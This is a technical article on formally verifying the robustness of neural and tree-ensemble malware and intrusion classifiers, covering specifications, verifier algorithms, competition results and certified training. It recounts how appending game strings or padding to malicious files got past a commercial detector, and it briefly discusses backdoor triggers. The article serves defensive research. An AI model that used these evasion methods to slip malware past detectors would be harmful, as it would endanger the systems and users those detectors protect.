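# Verifying the robustness of neural security classifiers under realistic input constraints

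## What does it mean to verify a security classifier?

A security classifier is a model that labels files, network traffic, messages or accounts as malicious or benign, or by type of threat. Antivirus products, spam filters and intrusion detectors (programs that watch a network for attacks) rely on such models. Many are neural networks, functions whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set by training on labelled examples. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. For a security classifier, the requirement usually has the form "no input of this kind gets the wrong label", and most of the difficulty is in defining which inputs count as "of this kind". Attackers can change a malicious program only in some ways, because it still has to run and do its harm. The changes they can make tend to differ from the sets of changes that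 proof tools handle easily.

### From a file to a label

In most security classifiers, a separate program called the feature extractor first turns the raw file, connection or message into a fixed list of numbers, which the classifier then reads. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a public benchmark for malware detection, includes the extractor's intermediate output for one real Windows program, so readers can follow the steps.

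The program is 33,334 bytes long. The extractor parses it by reading the headers and tables that Windows uses to load it. Among other things, it records that the program imports 41 functions from Windows libraries and that its main code section takes up 3,584 bytes. It then counts bytes and strings without using the file format, and finds 3,818 zero bytes and 170 readable strings. The model needs the same number of inputs for every file, but programs import different functions, so the extractor uses a formula to assign each library-and-function name to one of 1,024 slots, which become features. Two unrelated names can share a slot, so nobody can reliably recover the original list of names from the features.

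The second version of this extractor produces 2,381 numbers per file, and the current version, from *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), produces 2,568. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) writes the second version as a function φ from executables to vectors of length 2,381. The model turns the vector into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label.

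A network connection is processed the same way. Suppose an infected laptop contacts a server, sends a few small packets, receives a large reply and closes the connection. A sensor records the packets. The extractor groups those that belong together and computes a summary, which is the model's only input. The summary typically includes how long the connection lasted, how many packets and bytes went each way, and how the packets were spaced.

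The problem space consists of real objects, such as working programs and valid connections. The feature space consists of every vector the model could take as input, including many that no real object produces.

### Evasion, and why test accuracy does not measure it

Evasion is changing a malicious input so that the classifier labels it benign while it still does its harm. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* is one of several papers that put this in symbols, but the most useful version for what follows comes from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware. The attacker starts from a real object z and picks

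z* = the z′ in Ω(z) with the lowest score f(φ(z′)),

where Ω(z) is the set of changed versions of z that the attacker can make, φ is the extractor and f is the model's score for maliciousness. The attacker chooses among real objects, and the model receives only the vector.

A 2019 case shows how little effort evasion can take. Researchers at the security firm Skylight found that CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built on a neural network, was strongly biased toward rating files as benign if they contained strings from a particular video game. They added such strings to the end of malicious files. According to SC Media, this changed the product's score for a malicious version of the tool Mimikatz from −852 to +999, on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). The Tom's Hardware article *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass* reported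 that the method worked on all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 and on about 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists the flaw as affecting versions before July 21, 2019.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, because it estimates the error rate on files from the same source as the test files. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) explain that standard evaluation assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, which an attacker deliberately changes.

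Measurements by Joyce and colleagues illustrate the gap. They trained a standard malware detector, which used decision trees rather than a neural network, on 2.6 million files and tested it on files from the following twelve weeks. With false alarms on 1% of benign files, it caught 94.48% of the malware. They also tested it on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal had initially missed. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary score on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722.

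That comparison is between test sets with different shares of malicious files, half in the ordinary set and only about 2% in the harder one. This score drops when malicious files are scarce. But scarcity can't fully explain the lower score on the harder set, because the score was 0.8992 on a third set, which had under 1% malicious files and malware families absent from the training data. The 6,315 files had evaded other products, so an attacker who targets this detector could presumably do better.

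### Specifications

To prove a classifier correct, someone first has to write down what "correct" means, and for malware nobody knows how to do that in full. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks, if we could, we probably wouldn't need the neural network. Verification settles for partial requirements instead. A specification is a formal statement that every input meeting certain conditions must receive a certain output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the general shape:

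x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out.

D_in is the set of inputs the requirement covers, and D_out is the set of acceptable outputs. In practice, engineers commonly write the requirement in VNN-LIB, a small formal language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the language rigorously. A simple VNN-LIB file gives a lower and an upper bound for each input number, followed by an inequality between two of the network's outputs.

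By far the most studied specification is local robustness, the property that the label stays the same for all inputs in a stated region around one sample x. In its usual form:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x).

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single feature. The condition is that the label stays the same as long as no feature changes by more than ε, even if every feature changes at once. Researchers call the region of allowed inputs an ε-ball, although for this measure of distance it is a box. With 2,381 features, the box has 2^2381 corners, a number with 717 digits, and a network can also fail at points inside the box, so testing every point is infeasible.

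The usefulness of local robustness depends on ε. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that robustness within a negligible ε is little evidence of real robustness, while a very large ε includes inputs so different from x that a different label would be reasonable. Local robustness also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, since a detector that labels every input benign is perfectly robust by this definition.

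A global property is a specification that covers all inputs of a described kind, not only those near a given sample. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, give an example about cryptojacking, where a web page secretly mines cryptocurrency on its visitors' computers. Such pages often run many web workers. The property is that, with all other features equal, a page with more web workers never gets a lower suspicion score:

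for all x, x′ that differ only in feature j: if x_j ≤ x′_j, then score(x) ≤ score(x′).

A model would violate this global property if it scored a page with three workers below an otherwise identical page with one. The property covers every possible page, including pages that nobody has collected yet, which is why Chen and colleagues prefer it for security. Local proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of particular test samples. Future malware may lie outside all of those neighbourhoods, and an attacker can start from a sample where local robustness fails. However, a global property is much harder to satisfy without losing accuracy.

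### Proved, broken or unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a specification and tries to determine whether the model satisfies the specification. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes the possible results from Marabou, a widely used verifier. Marabou can return a proof that the property holds, or a counterexample, which is a concrete input that meets the input conditions but gets the wrong output. It can also stop without a conclusion because it ran out of time or its method could not resolve the question.

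Two terms describe how far to trust these answers. A verifier is sound if its proofs are never wrong about the mathematical model it analyses. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either "proved" or "broken". Soundness alone is cheap, since a verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is perfectly sound. Completeness is expensive: the underlying problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. Meng and colleagues describe the result as a choice of two out of three among soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time. Recent tools for large networks mostly give up completeness. They reason about an approximation that includes everything the network can do and some things it can't, so they sometimes fail to prove a property that is in fact true. (The algorithms are the subject of the next section.)

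A verifier's proof is about the mathematical model it analyses. Verifiers often treat a network as arithmetic on exact real numbers, as Roy and colleagues note. The deployed network rounds at every step, so a proof that is valid for the exact version can in principle fail for the rounded one.

Researchers summarize many local results as certified robust accuracy, the share of test samples that the model labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. Without the correctness condition, a detector that labels everything benign would score 100%, because its label never changes. Suppose a detector labels 960 of 1,000 test files correctly, and for those 960 the verifier returns 700 proofs, 150 counterexamples and 110 unknowns. Ordinary accuracy is 96% and certified robust accuracy is 70%. The true robust accuracy is between 70% and 81%, depending on the unknowns, so a low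 certified figure can result from a weak verifier as well as a weak model.

### A failed attack is not a proof

Attacking a model to look for failures takes less computation than proving that none exist. Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to do this. Starting from a malicious sample, their procedure repeatedly changes the features in the direction that lowers the model's score fastest, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. If it finds an input that crosses the threshold, the model is not robust in feature space. A failed search provides very little evidence of robustness, because the procedure can get stuck where no small step lowers the score even though a successful evasion exists further away, a limitation Biggio and colleagues acknowledge. A proof rules out evasion at every point in the region, including points that no known attack would reach.

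In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model and adds the resulting inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. This often makes the model harder to fool, but it gives no guarantee about inputs the attack didn't find. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says that people adopt many defences in this field because they appear to work in practice, and that new attack techniques may defeat them. A developer can also run a verifier after adversarial training, and the result applies to the finished model regardless of how it was trained.

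A proof is also limited, because it covers only a set of inputs that someone has to declare. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, describes neural network verification as determining whether *any* input within a declared set can change the output.

### Why the ε-ball fits security data badly

The ε-ball came from image recognition, where the idea was to change pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture. A small cap on the change to each pixel approximates this reasonably well. Meng and colleagues trace the popularity of the ‖·‖∞ distance to an early attack on image classifiers that used the same cap. Files have no equivalent of an imperceptible change, because nobody looks at the bytes. The attacker's constraint is that the program must keep working.

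CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attack* explains that appending text to a Windows program can change its feature vector without changing how the program runs. If an attacker appends 33,334 copies of the letter A to the same 33,334-byte program, the file size doubles, the share of zero bytes falls from 11.5% to 5.7%, and the share of the letter A rises to at least one half. Unless the original was already mostly As, the new vector is far outside a ball with ε = 0.1 on the byte shares, so a proof for that ball does not cover this easy attack.

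The same ball also contains a vector in which all 256 byte shares are 0.01 higher. These shares add up to 3.56, but a file's byte shares must add up to 1, so no file has this vector. If a verifier returns this vector, it has found a spurious counterexample, one that no attacker can use.

Making the ball bigger doesn't help. At ε = 0.5 it would contain the padded file, but also the byte shares of nearly every other file, including benign ones, so a detector could meet the specification only by largely ignoring byte counts. Biggio and colleagues had already argued that the distance measure should depend on the application and reflect the attacker's effort. For spam, that might be the number of words a sender can change before the message loses its point. They also noted that an attacker can add content to a PDF file but can't feasibly remove it, and that one addition may change several features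 at once.

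## How does a verifier reach its answer, and how large a model can it handle?

Most neural network verifiers start from the set of allowed inputs and compute bounds on every intermediate value in the network, ending with bounds on the score. If the lower bound on a modified malicious sample's score is still on the malicious side of the threshold, no input in the set evades the classifier. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the verifier splits the set into parts and tries again on each part.

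### A detector with three features

Suppose a detector reads three numbers about a network flow (the traffic of one connection): the kilobytes f that the client sent, the kilobytes g that the server sent, and the total t. Its score is

s = ReLU(f − g) − 1.5·ReLU(t − 3) + 0.25,

and a score above 0 means malicious. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. It is the most common source of non-linearity in the networks that people verify. In this detector, ReLU(f − g) raises the score when the client sends more than it receives, as it might when someone is stealing data, and ReLU(t − 3) lowers the score of large flows.

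The sample (f, g, t) = (2, 1, 3) scores 1 − 0 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the detector labels it malicious. A local robustness query with radius 1 lets f range from 1 to 3, g from 0 to 2, and t from 2 to 4. The verifier has to determine whether s stays above 0 for every input in these ranges.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is to carry a lowest and a highest value through each step of the calculation. Over this ball, f − g is lowest at 1 − 2 = −1 and highest at 3 − 0 = 3, so it lies in [−1, 3]. Similarly, t − 3 lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so ReLU(f − g) lies in [0, 3] and ReLU(t − 3) in [0, 1]. Combining the worst cases gives

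s ≥ 0 − 1.5·1 + 0.25 = −1.25.

A negative lower bound doesn't prove that the detector fails, because interval arithmetic can be too pessimistic. Here it is exact: the point (1, 2, 4) is in the ball and scores −1.25. The verifier returns it as a counterexample. (It is a spurious one, since 1 + 2 is not 4, and a later section adds that constraint to the query.)

For a smaller radius r, the lowest value of f − g is 1 − 2r and the highest value of t − 3 is r. As long as r is at most one half, this gives

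s ≥ (1 − 2r) − 1.5r + 0.25 = 1.25 − 3.5r,

which is positive when r is below 5/14, or about 0.357. At exactly 5/14, one corner of the ball scores 0 and the detector labels it benign. No verifier could do better than 5/14 on this query, however sophisticated it was.

### Linear relaxation

Interval bounds were exact in that example only because the two ReLUs share no inputs. Consider a variant of the detector in which both of them read f:

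s′ = ReLU(f − g) − 1.5·ReLU(f − 2) + 0.6.

Over the same ball, interval arithmetic gives s′ ≥ 0 − 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9. Reaching that value would require f = 3 and f − g ≤ 0, so g would have to be at least 3, but g is at most 2 in the ball. The true minimum is 0.1, at f = 3 and g = 2. The variant is therefore robust at radius 1, but interval arithmetic can't prove it.

Linear relaxation does better by replacing each ReLU with straight-line limits that depend on its input. Write z for the input of ReLU(f − g) and h for its output. With z in [−1, 3], the graph of the ReLU is flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to the point (3, 3). The straight line between the two ends lies on or above the graph:

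h ≤ 0.75(z + 1).

For a ReLU with input z in the range [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These three bounds enclose a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The lower bound h ≥ αz also holds for any slope α between 0 and 1.

The same formula gives ReLU(f − 2) ≤ 0.5(f − 1). To bound s′ from below, the verifier uses a lower line for the ReLU with a positive weight and the upper line for the ReLU with a negative weight:

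s′ ≥ α(f − g) − 0.75(f − 1) + 0.6 = (α − 0.75)f − αg + 1.35.

The two contributions of f now partly cancel, which they could not do under interval arithmetic. With α = 0.75 they cancel completely, and the bound is −0.75·2 + 1.35 = −0.15. With α = 0 the bound is −0.9, no better than before, so the choice of slope matters. α,β-CROWN, which won the last two annual verifier competitions, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

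Some tools track shared inputs explicitly. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear inequalities limiting the weights. The ball in the example becomes f = 2 + a₁ and g = 1 + a₂, with a₁ and a₂ between −1 and 1. Then f − g = 1 + a₁ − a₂ and f − 2 = a₁. Both contain a₁, so the two values move together.

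### Exact encodings

The triangle contains points that the ReLU can't produce, which is why −0.15 is below the true 0.1. An exact encoding removes those points but requires a choice between two cases for each ReLU.

In mixed-integer programming, a solver optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For ReLU(f − g) the encoding adds a switch d that is either 0 or 1:

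h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 3d, h ≤ z + 1 − d.

These constraints force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. The solver minimises the score over all inputs and switch settings. If d can take fractional values, the largest possible h is exactly 0.75(z + 1), so the triangle relaxation is this encoding without the requirement that d be a whole number.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. For each ReLU, the encoding includes the constraint "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". The solver looks for a counterexample by choosing one side for a ReLU and checking whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. If they don't, it backtracks and records the failed combination of choices so that it never tries it again. The verifier NeuralSAT adapts this technique to neural networks. For ReLU networks, either encoding makes the verifier complete.

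### Branch and bound

The strongest current tools combine case splitting with bounds that take little compute. On the variant detector, the relaxation gave a bound of −0.15, so the verifier splits the ball at f = 2.

- If f ≥ 2, then ReLU(f − 2) is simply f − 2. Since g is at most 2, f − g is never negative either. The score becomes s′ = 3.6 − 0.5f − g, which is at least 3.6 − 1.5 − 2 = 0.1.
- If f ≤ 2, then ReLU(f − 2) is 0, and s′ is at least 0.6.

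Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof.

The verifier usually begins with a quick attack, since a counterexample ends the search at once. Then it bounds the score over the whole region, discards every part with a positive bound, and splits the parts that remain. On a large network it repeats the bounding and splitting thousands of times or more. It can split on an input feature, which works well when there are few of them, or on the sign of a ReLU's input. Once it has fixed the sign for every undecided ReLU, the network is linear on that part, and a linear solver can settle the question exactly. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for including the constraints from these splits in the bounds. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on this design, with the bounds computed on graphics processors.

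### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU is unstable for a given region if its input can be either positive or negative there. Stable ReLUs add almost no computation, because each one acts as either the identity or zero throughout the region. Each unstable ReLU can act as either, so k of them allow up to 2^k combinations, or about 10^15 for k = 50.

Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the search for a counterexample is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes this as the standard argument for placing the problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence. If a counterexample exists, the evidence is the on/off pattern of the ReLUs.

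Researchers show that the problem is also among the hardest in NP by translating logical puzzles into networks. In one such puzzle, 3-SAT, variables are true or false, each clause joins three conditions with "or", and the task is to satisfy every clause. Wurm gives the network one input for each variable. Two ReLUs represent "x is true" as 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 when x = 1 and 0 when x = 0. A similar pair represents "x is false". For each clause, the network adds up the three conditions and caps the sum at 1, again with two ReLUs. The output is the sum over all clauses, so for inputs of 0 and 1 it equals the number of clauses satisfied. A fractional input never scores higher than the 0/1 input it rounds to.

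If the puzzle has m clauses and the specification is "the output is always below m", a counterexample is a solution of the puzzle. A fast method for finding counterexamples would then solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, because the network needs only 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides its inputs for n variables, or 1,201 for 100 variables and 400 clauses. Finding a counterexample is therefore NP-complete, and proving that none exists is co-NP-complete, where co-NP is the corresponding class for "no" answers.

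This describes the worst case. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Three tools solved all of them within the time limit, and a fourth solved 59.

The number of unstable ReLUs explains much of the difficulty of verification in practice. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark tests this almost directly, because its generator rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the network still computes the same function. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of that benchmark, and the tool nnenum solved 10.9%. nnenum had solved every query on the aircraft networks from which some of the originals were taken, but the other originals came from image classifiers, so not all of its drop is due to the rewriting.

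Depth adds unstable ReLUs because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's bounds, including their errors. If every neuron adds ten inputs with weights of ±0.5, interval arithmetic makes the ranges five times wider at each layer, except where ReLUs cut them off. A width of 0.02 at the input could grow to 12.5 after four layers, and a range that wide will often include zero. Larger input regions also add unstable ReLUs. In the original three-feature detector, ReLU(f − g) is stable for every radius below 0.5 and unstable above it.

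### Properties other than robustness

Wurm's paper also classifies the complexity of other properties that matter for security. Monotonicity (the web-worker example in the previous section) and non-interference (the output reveals nothing about a private part of the input) are both co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, like an ordinary query about intervals. Wurm shows that existing checkers can decide these properties without modification, but the amount of computation needed in practice still differs. A monotonicity query compares two inputs, so the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network, and a global version covers such a wide region that most ReLUs are likely to be unstable.

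Verifying that a model has no backdoor is harder than verifying its robustness. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a certain pattern, called a trigger, and is planted through the training data. For example, a string might cause a malware detector to label any file benign. The verifier must determine whether any trigger works on all inputs of interest. For triggers drawn from a fixed list of values, this problem is one level above robustness in the hierarchy of complexity classes. A reasonable number of robustness queries therefore can't solve it unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider unlikely.

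The problem gets harder again if the weights can vary, for example because an attacker flipped bits in memory. An unknown weight then multiplies an unknown value from the previous layer, so the constraints are no longer linear. Wurm proves that the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs.

### What the competitions measure

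The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the best public evidence on how large a network verifiers can handle. Its organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. In 2025 the time limits included 20 seconds for small text classifiers, 100 seconds for image classifiers and 480 seconds for traffic-sign networks.

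In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. A single benchmark of tiny text classifiers supplied 1,080 of these. Without it, the share is 92%. The results for individual benchmarks, including three from the extended track, vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (chatbot sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
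| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| ViT (images, transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| malbeware (malware) | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
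| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

In these benchmarks, a network's parameter count predicts little about whether a verifier can handle it. α,β-CROWN solved every query about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only five-eighths of the queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000. One reason is the choice of queries. Some of the VGGNet16 queries let only a single pixel change, while the transformer benchmark excludes instances that a simple bounding method could prove or for which an attack quickly found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN also solved 99% of a benchmark with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, but that benchmark's queries concern camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

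A problem also counts as "solved" whether the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample. For the aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs, every answer was a counterexample, so the 100% solved rate is no evidence that verifiers can prove properties of networks with that many inputs.

Results also depend on the tool. On malbeware, the competition's malware benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances, NeuralSAT 97.3%, PyRAT 92.7% and NNV 35.3%. The perfect score shows that current tools can answer such queries about convolutional malware classifiers of this size. It does not show whether the queries resemble real evasion, and Kaulen and colleagues do not describe which changes to a file the benchmark's queries allow.

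Some of the "proofs" reported in the competition were wrong. In one benchmark of 50 instances, the designers had made every property false, with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the instances and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN made no such mistakes, but its developers had proposed the benchmark. SobolBox, which samples points and searches near the extremes, did much worse. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in checking counterexamples, they marked 403 of its 1,031 answers on the chatbot benchmark as wrong. Its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. A soundness theorem about an algorithm therefore guarantees correct proofs only if the program implements the algorithm correctly, and a sampling tool has no such theorem.

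The 2026 competition was larger, with 3,373 instances and 467 networks in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN again came first. The runner-up was Vibecheck, a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant. Malbeware returned with three networks, 150 instances and a total time allowance of 4.2 hours, or about 100 seconds per instance. Tumlin and colleagues include another malware benchmark in NNV3, and *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) provides one with a public model and VNN-LIB specifications.

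### How this compares with security classifiers in use

Vendors rarely publish the sizes of their models, so the nearest comparison is with public detectors. A network that reads the 2,381 or 2,568 EMBER features has fewer inputs than the malbeware networks. If it also has at most about a million parameters, current tools often finish on networks of that size in a minute or two, provided that the region is small. A network that reads raw bytes has many more inputs. Even the 33,334-byte program from the previous section has about eight times as many bytes as a malbeware network has inputs, and many programs are megabytes long.

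Input count is also a poor guide to the difficulty of security queries. An image query typically allows a tiny change to every pixel, whereas an attacker who pads a file changes a few features by a large amount. Those large changes can make many ReLUs unstable even if the other 2,000 features stay fixed. But a verifier can split effectively on inputs when only a few vary. Competition scores for small changes to all inputs therefore don't directly predict a verifier's performance on either kind of classifier.

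### Verifying tree ensembles

Many security classifiers have no ReLUs. The EMBER2024 detector, for instance, uses boosted decision trees. Each tree compares features with thresholds, one after another, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. The model adds the numbers from all its trees and compares the sum with a threshold.

For an input region in the shape of a box, a verifier can list the leaves that the box reaches in each tree and add up the lowest value from each tree. As with intervals, this ignores that the trees share inputs. For example, suppose two trees both test whether t is at most 3.5. Tree A gives +1 if it is and −0.5 if not, and tree B gives −0.4 if it is and +1 if not. For t between 2 and 4, adding the lowest leaves gives −0.9. If the verifier splits the box at 3.5, the sum is 0.6 on one side and 0.5 on the other, which proves that the score is positive throughout the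 box.

VoTE, a verifier built for tree ensembles, automates this. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the method in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. VoTE pairs each box with a set that includes every label the model can give there. A box passes if the set contains only the required label and fails if that label is missing. Otherwise VoTE splits the box and tries again. An ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into finitely many boxes, and the model's output is constant within each one, so splitting along the thresholds eventually gives an exact answer. The number of boxes can still be very large, since a region that crosses one threshold in each of 20 features contains more than a million.

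VoTE normally stops at the first failing box. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani changed it to collect every failing box around their training and validation samples. Their system, Iceman, flags live traffic that falls inside or close to one of these boxes as a possible evasion attempt. This assumes that attackers' changes will resemble the ones the query allowed.

### Training a model so that a proof is possible

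If a verifier finds many counterexamples, the developer needs a different model, but adversarial training may not produce a robust one. The chatbot benchmark's designers trained its networks with attacks inside the same kind of regions that the competition later tested, yet α,β-CROWN still found counterexamples in 647 of 1,080 regions. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani verified tree ensembles before and after adversarial training and found that the training had made them easier to evade.

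In certified training, the developer computes the worst score that the bounds allow over the whole region at each training step, then adjusts the weights to improve it. This works with ordinary gradient descent because the bounds are built from the same simple operations as the network. Interval-bound training computes the bounds with the interval method, while set-based training uses richer shapes that record which values depend on the same inputs.

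Suppose the developer wants the original three-feature detector to be robust at radius 0.5. The lowest possible value of f − g is then 0, and the highest value of t − 3 is 0.5. The bound is 0.25 − 0.5w, where w is the weight on ReLU(t − 3). With w = 1.5, the bound is −0.5. If training lowers w to 0.4, the bound rises to 0.05 and the proof succeeds.

The new weight causes a false alarm on the benign flow (3, 2, 5), which the original detector scores at 1 − 3 + 0.25 = −1.75 and the new one scores at 0.45. The detector became more robust by relying less on total traffic, which was what identified this flow as benign. Certified training tends to reduce accuracy when the region is large, and this is especially wasteful if much of the region consists of inputs that no attacker can produce.

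Training can also alternate with verification, as in Chen and colleagues' method for enforcing the global properties described in the previous section. The verifier looks for a counterexample, training corrects the model, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that the properties hold. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani doubt that this scales, since one feature between 0 and 1 can take 1,065,353,217 different values in 32-bit arithmetic. That count probably overstates the difficulty, because correcting one counterexample usually changes the model's behaviour on nearby inputs too. Still, the cycle is not guaranteed to end quickly or to produce a useful model.

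### Models that change every week

Security teams retrain their classifiers often because malware changes, and a proof about last week's weights does not by itself apply to this week's. Repeating all the work can take a long time. At 100 seconds each, 10,000 local queries take up to eleven and a half days on one machine.

Incremental verification reuses parts of the old search, and the most useful part is usually the list of splits. In the variant detector, the proof needed a split at f = 2. Suppose retraining changes the weight on ReLU(f − 2) from 1.5 to 1.55. The verifier can start with the two halves, where it finds lower bounds of 0.05 and 0.6, so the property still holds. If the new weight is 1.7, the bound for f ≥ 2 falls to −0.1, and the point f = 3, g = 2 is a counterexample. The verifier only has to do new work where the old proof fails. It can also test the old counterexamples on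 the new model first, which takes one model run each.

A search that ends with L parts has also examined L − 1 larger regions, so skipping those regions avoids just under half of the bound computations. Not repeating splits that turned out to be useless saves more. But the old splits may no longer be good if retraining has changed the weights a lot, and the old regions have the wrong number of dimensions if the developer has changed the number of features, as EMBER's did.

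Boosted trees allow a simpler shortcut when an update only adds trees. In the two-tree example, the score was at least 0.5 throughout the region. If every leaf of a new tree is above −0.5, the total stays positive, so the old proof still holds and the verifier doesn't need to search again.

A developer could also try to prove the property in advance for all weights within some range, which would cover any later update inside that range. NNV3 can handle ranges of weights, though this feature was designed for rounding and hardware faults. On a small digit-recognition network, Tumlin and colleagues let the weights of one layer vary by 0.2% of that layer's weight range and proved that the label stayed correct for 69 of 100 test images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Retraining usually changes the weights in every layer, often by more than that. The computation NNV3's method needs rises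 steeply with the number and width of the layers that vary, so re-checking the old splits is more realistic for now.

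## What happened when standard robustness was verified for malware classifiers?

The first researchers to verify malware classifiers mostly checked local robustness within a box, the specification that verifiers already supported. In an early attempt, one team automatically translated a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs into an equivalent set of equations. For a given file, they then checked whether any slight variation of the network's input could change the output. They published only preliminary results, but proposed using the method to certify detectors and to find flaws that developers could fix.

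In a fuller experiment, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (*Case Study*, 2024) trained six small networks, all with test accuracies of 98% or 99%, and checked them with two verifiers, NNV and nnenum. For the simplest malware detector, the verifiers certified 19% or 96% of samples at the same ε, depending on which features could change.

### Scaling each change to the feature's range

Three of the networks detect malware from feature vectors. The data came from BODMAS, a public collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs. Each vector has 2,381 numbers, as in version 2 of the EMBER extractor. One detector has no hidden layer, so its scores are weighted sums of the features. The other two each have one hidden layer, with 4 and 16 ReLUs respectively, and the largest has only about 38,000 parameters.

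Some features are flags that are 0 or 1 while others reach into the billions, so one cap on the change to every feature would make little sense. Robinette and colleagues instead set the cap as a percentage of each feature's range:

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε · (max_i − min_i).

For a feature that runs from 3 to 567, ε = 0.1% allows a change of about 0.56 in either direction.

They also sorted the features by type:

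| Type | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 5 | entropy of the file (how random its bytes look) |
| Discrete with a large range | 34 | number of imported libraries |
| Memory-related | 16 | file size |
| Binary | 5 | presence of a debug section |
| Categorical | 8 | machine type |
| Hashed | 2,091 | hash of the target system type |
| No type given | 222 | |

They argued that small numerical changes make sense only for continuous and discrete features. No change to a file moves a flag 0.1% of the way from 0 to 1, for example. They therefore verified the same 100 test samples in four ways: letting all features vary, only the 39 continuous and discrete features, only the continuous ones, and only the discrete ones.

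NNV began each query by testing 500 random points in the box. If none got the wrong label, it bounded the outputs with a quick approximation and then, if necessary, with a tighter one. nnenum also starts from approximations, but refines them where they are too loose. These are the percentages of samples that nnenum certified:

| Features free to vary | ε | No hidden layer | 4 ReLUs | 16 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
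| All 2,381 | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| | 0.05% | 61 | 73 | 71 |
| | 0.1% | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| 39 continuous and discrete | 0.01% | 98 | 100 | 100 |
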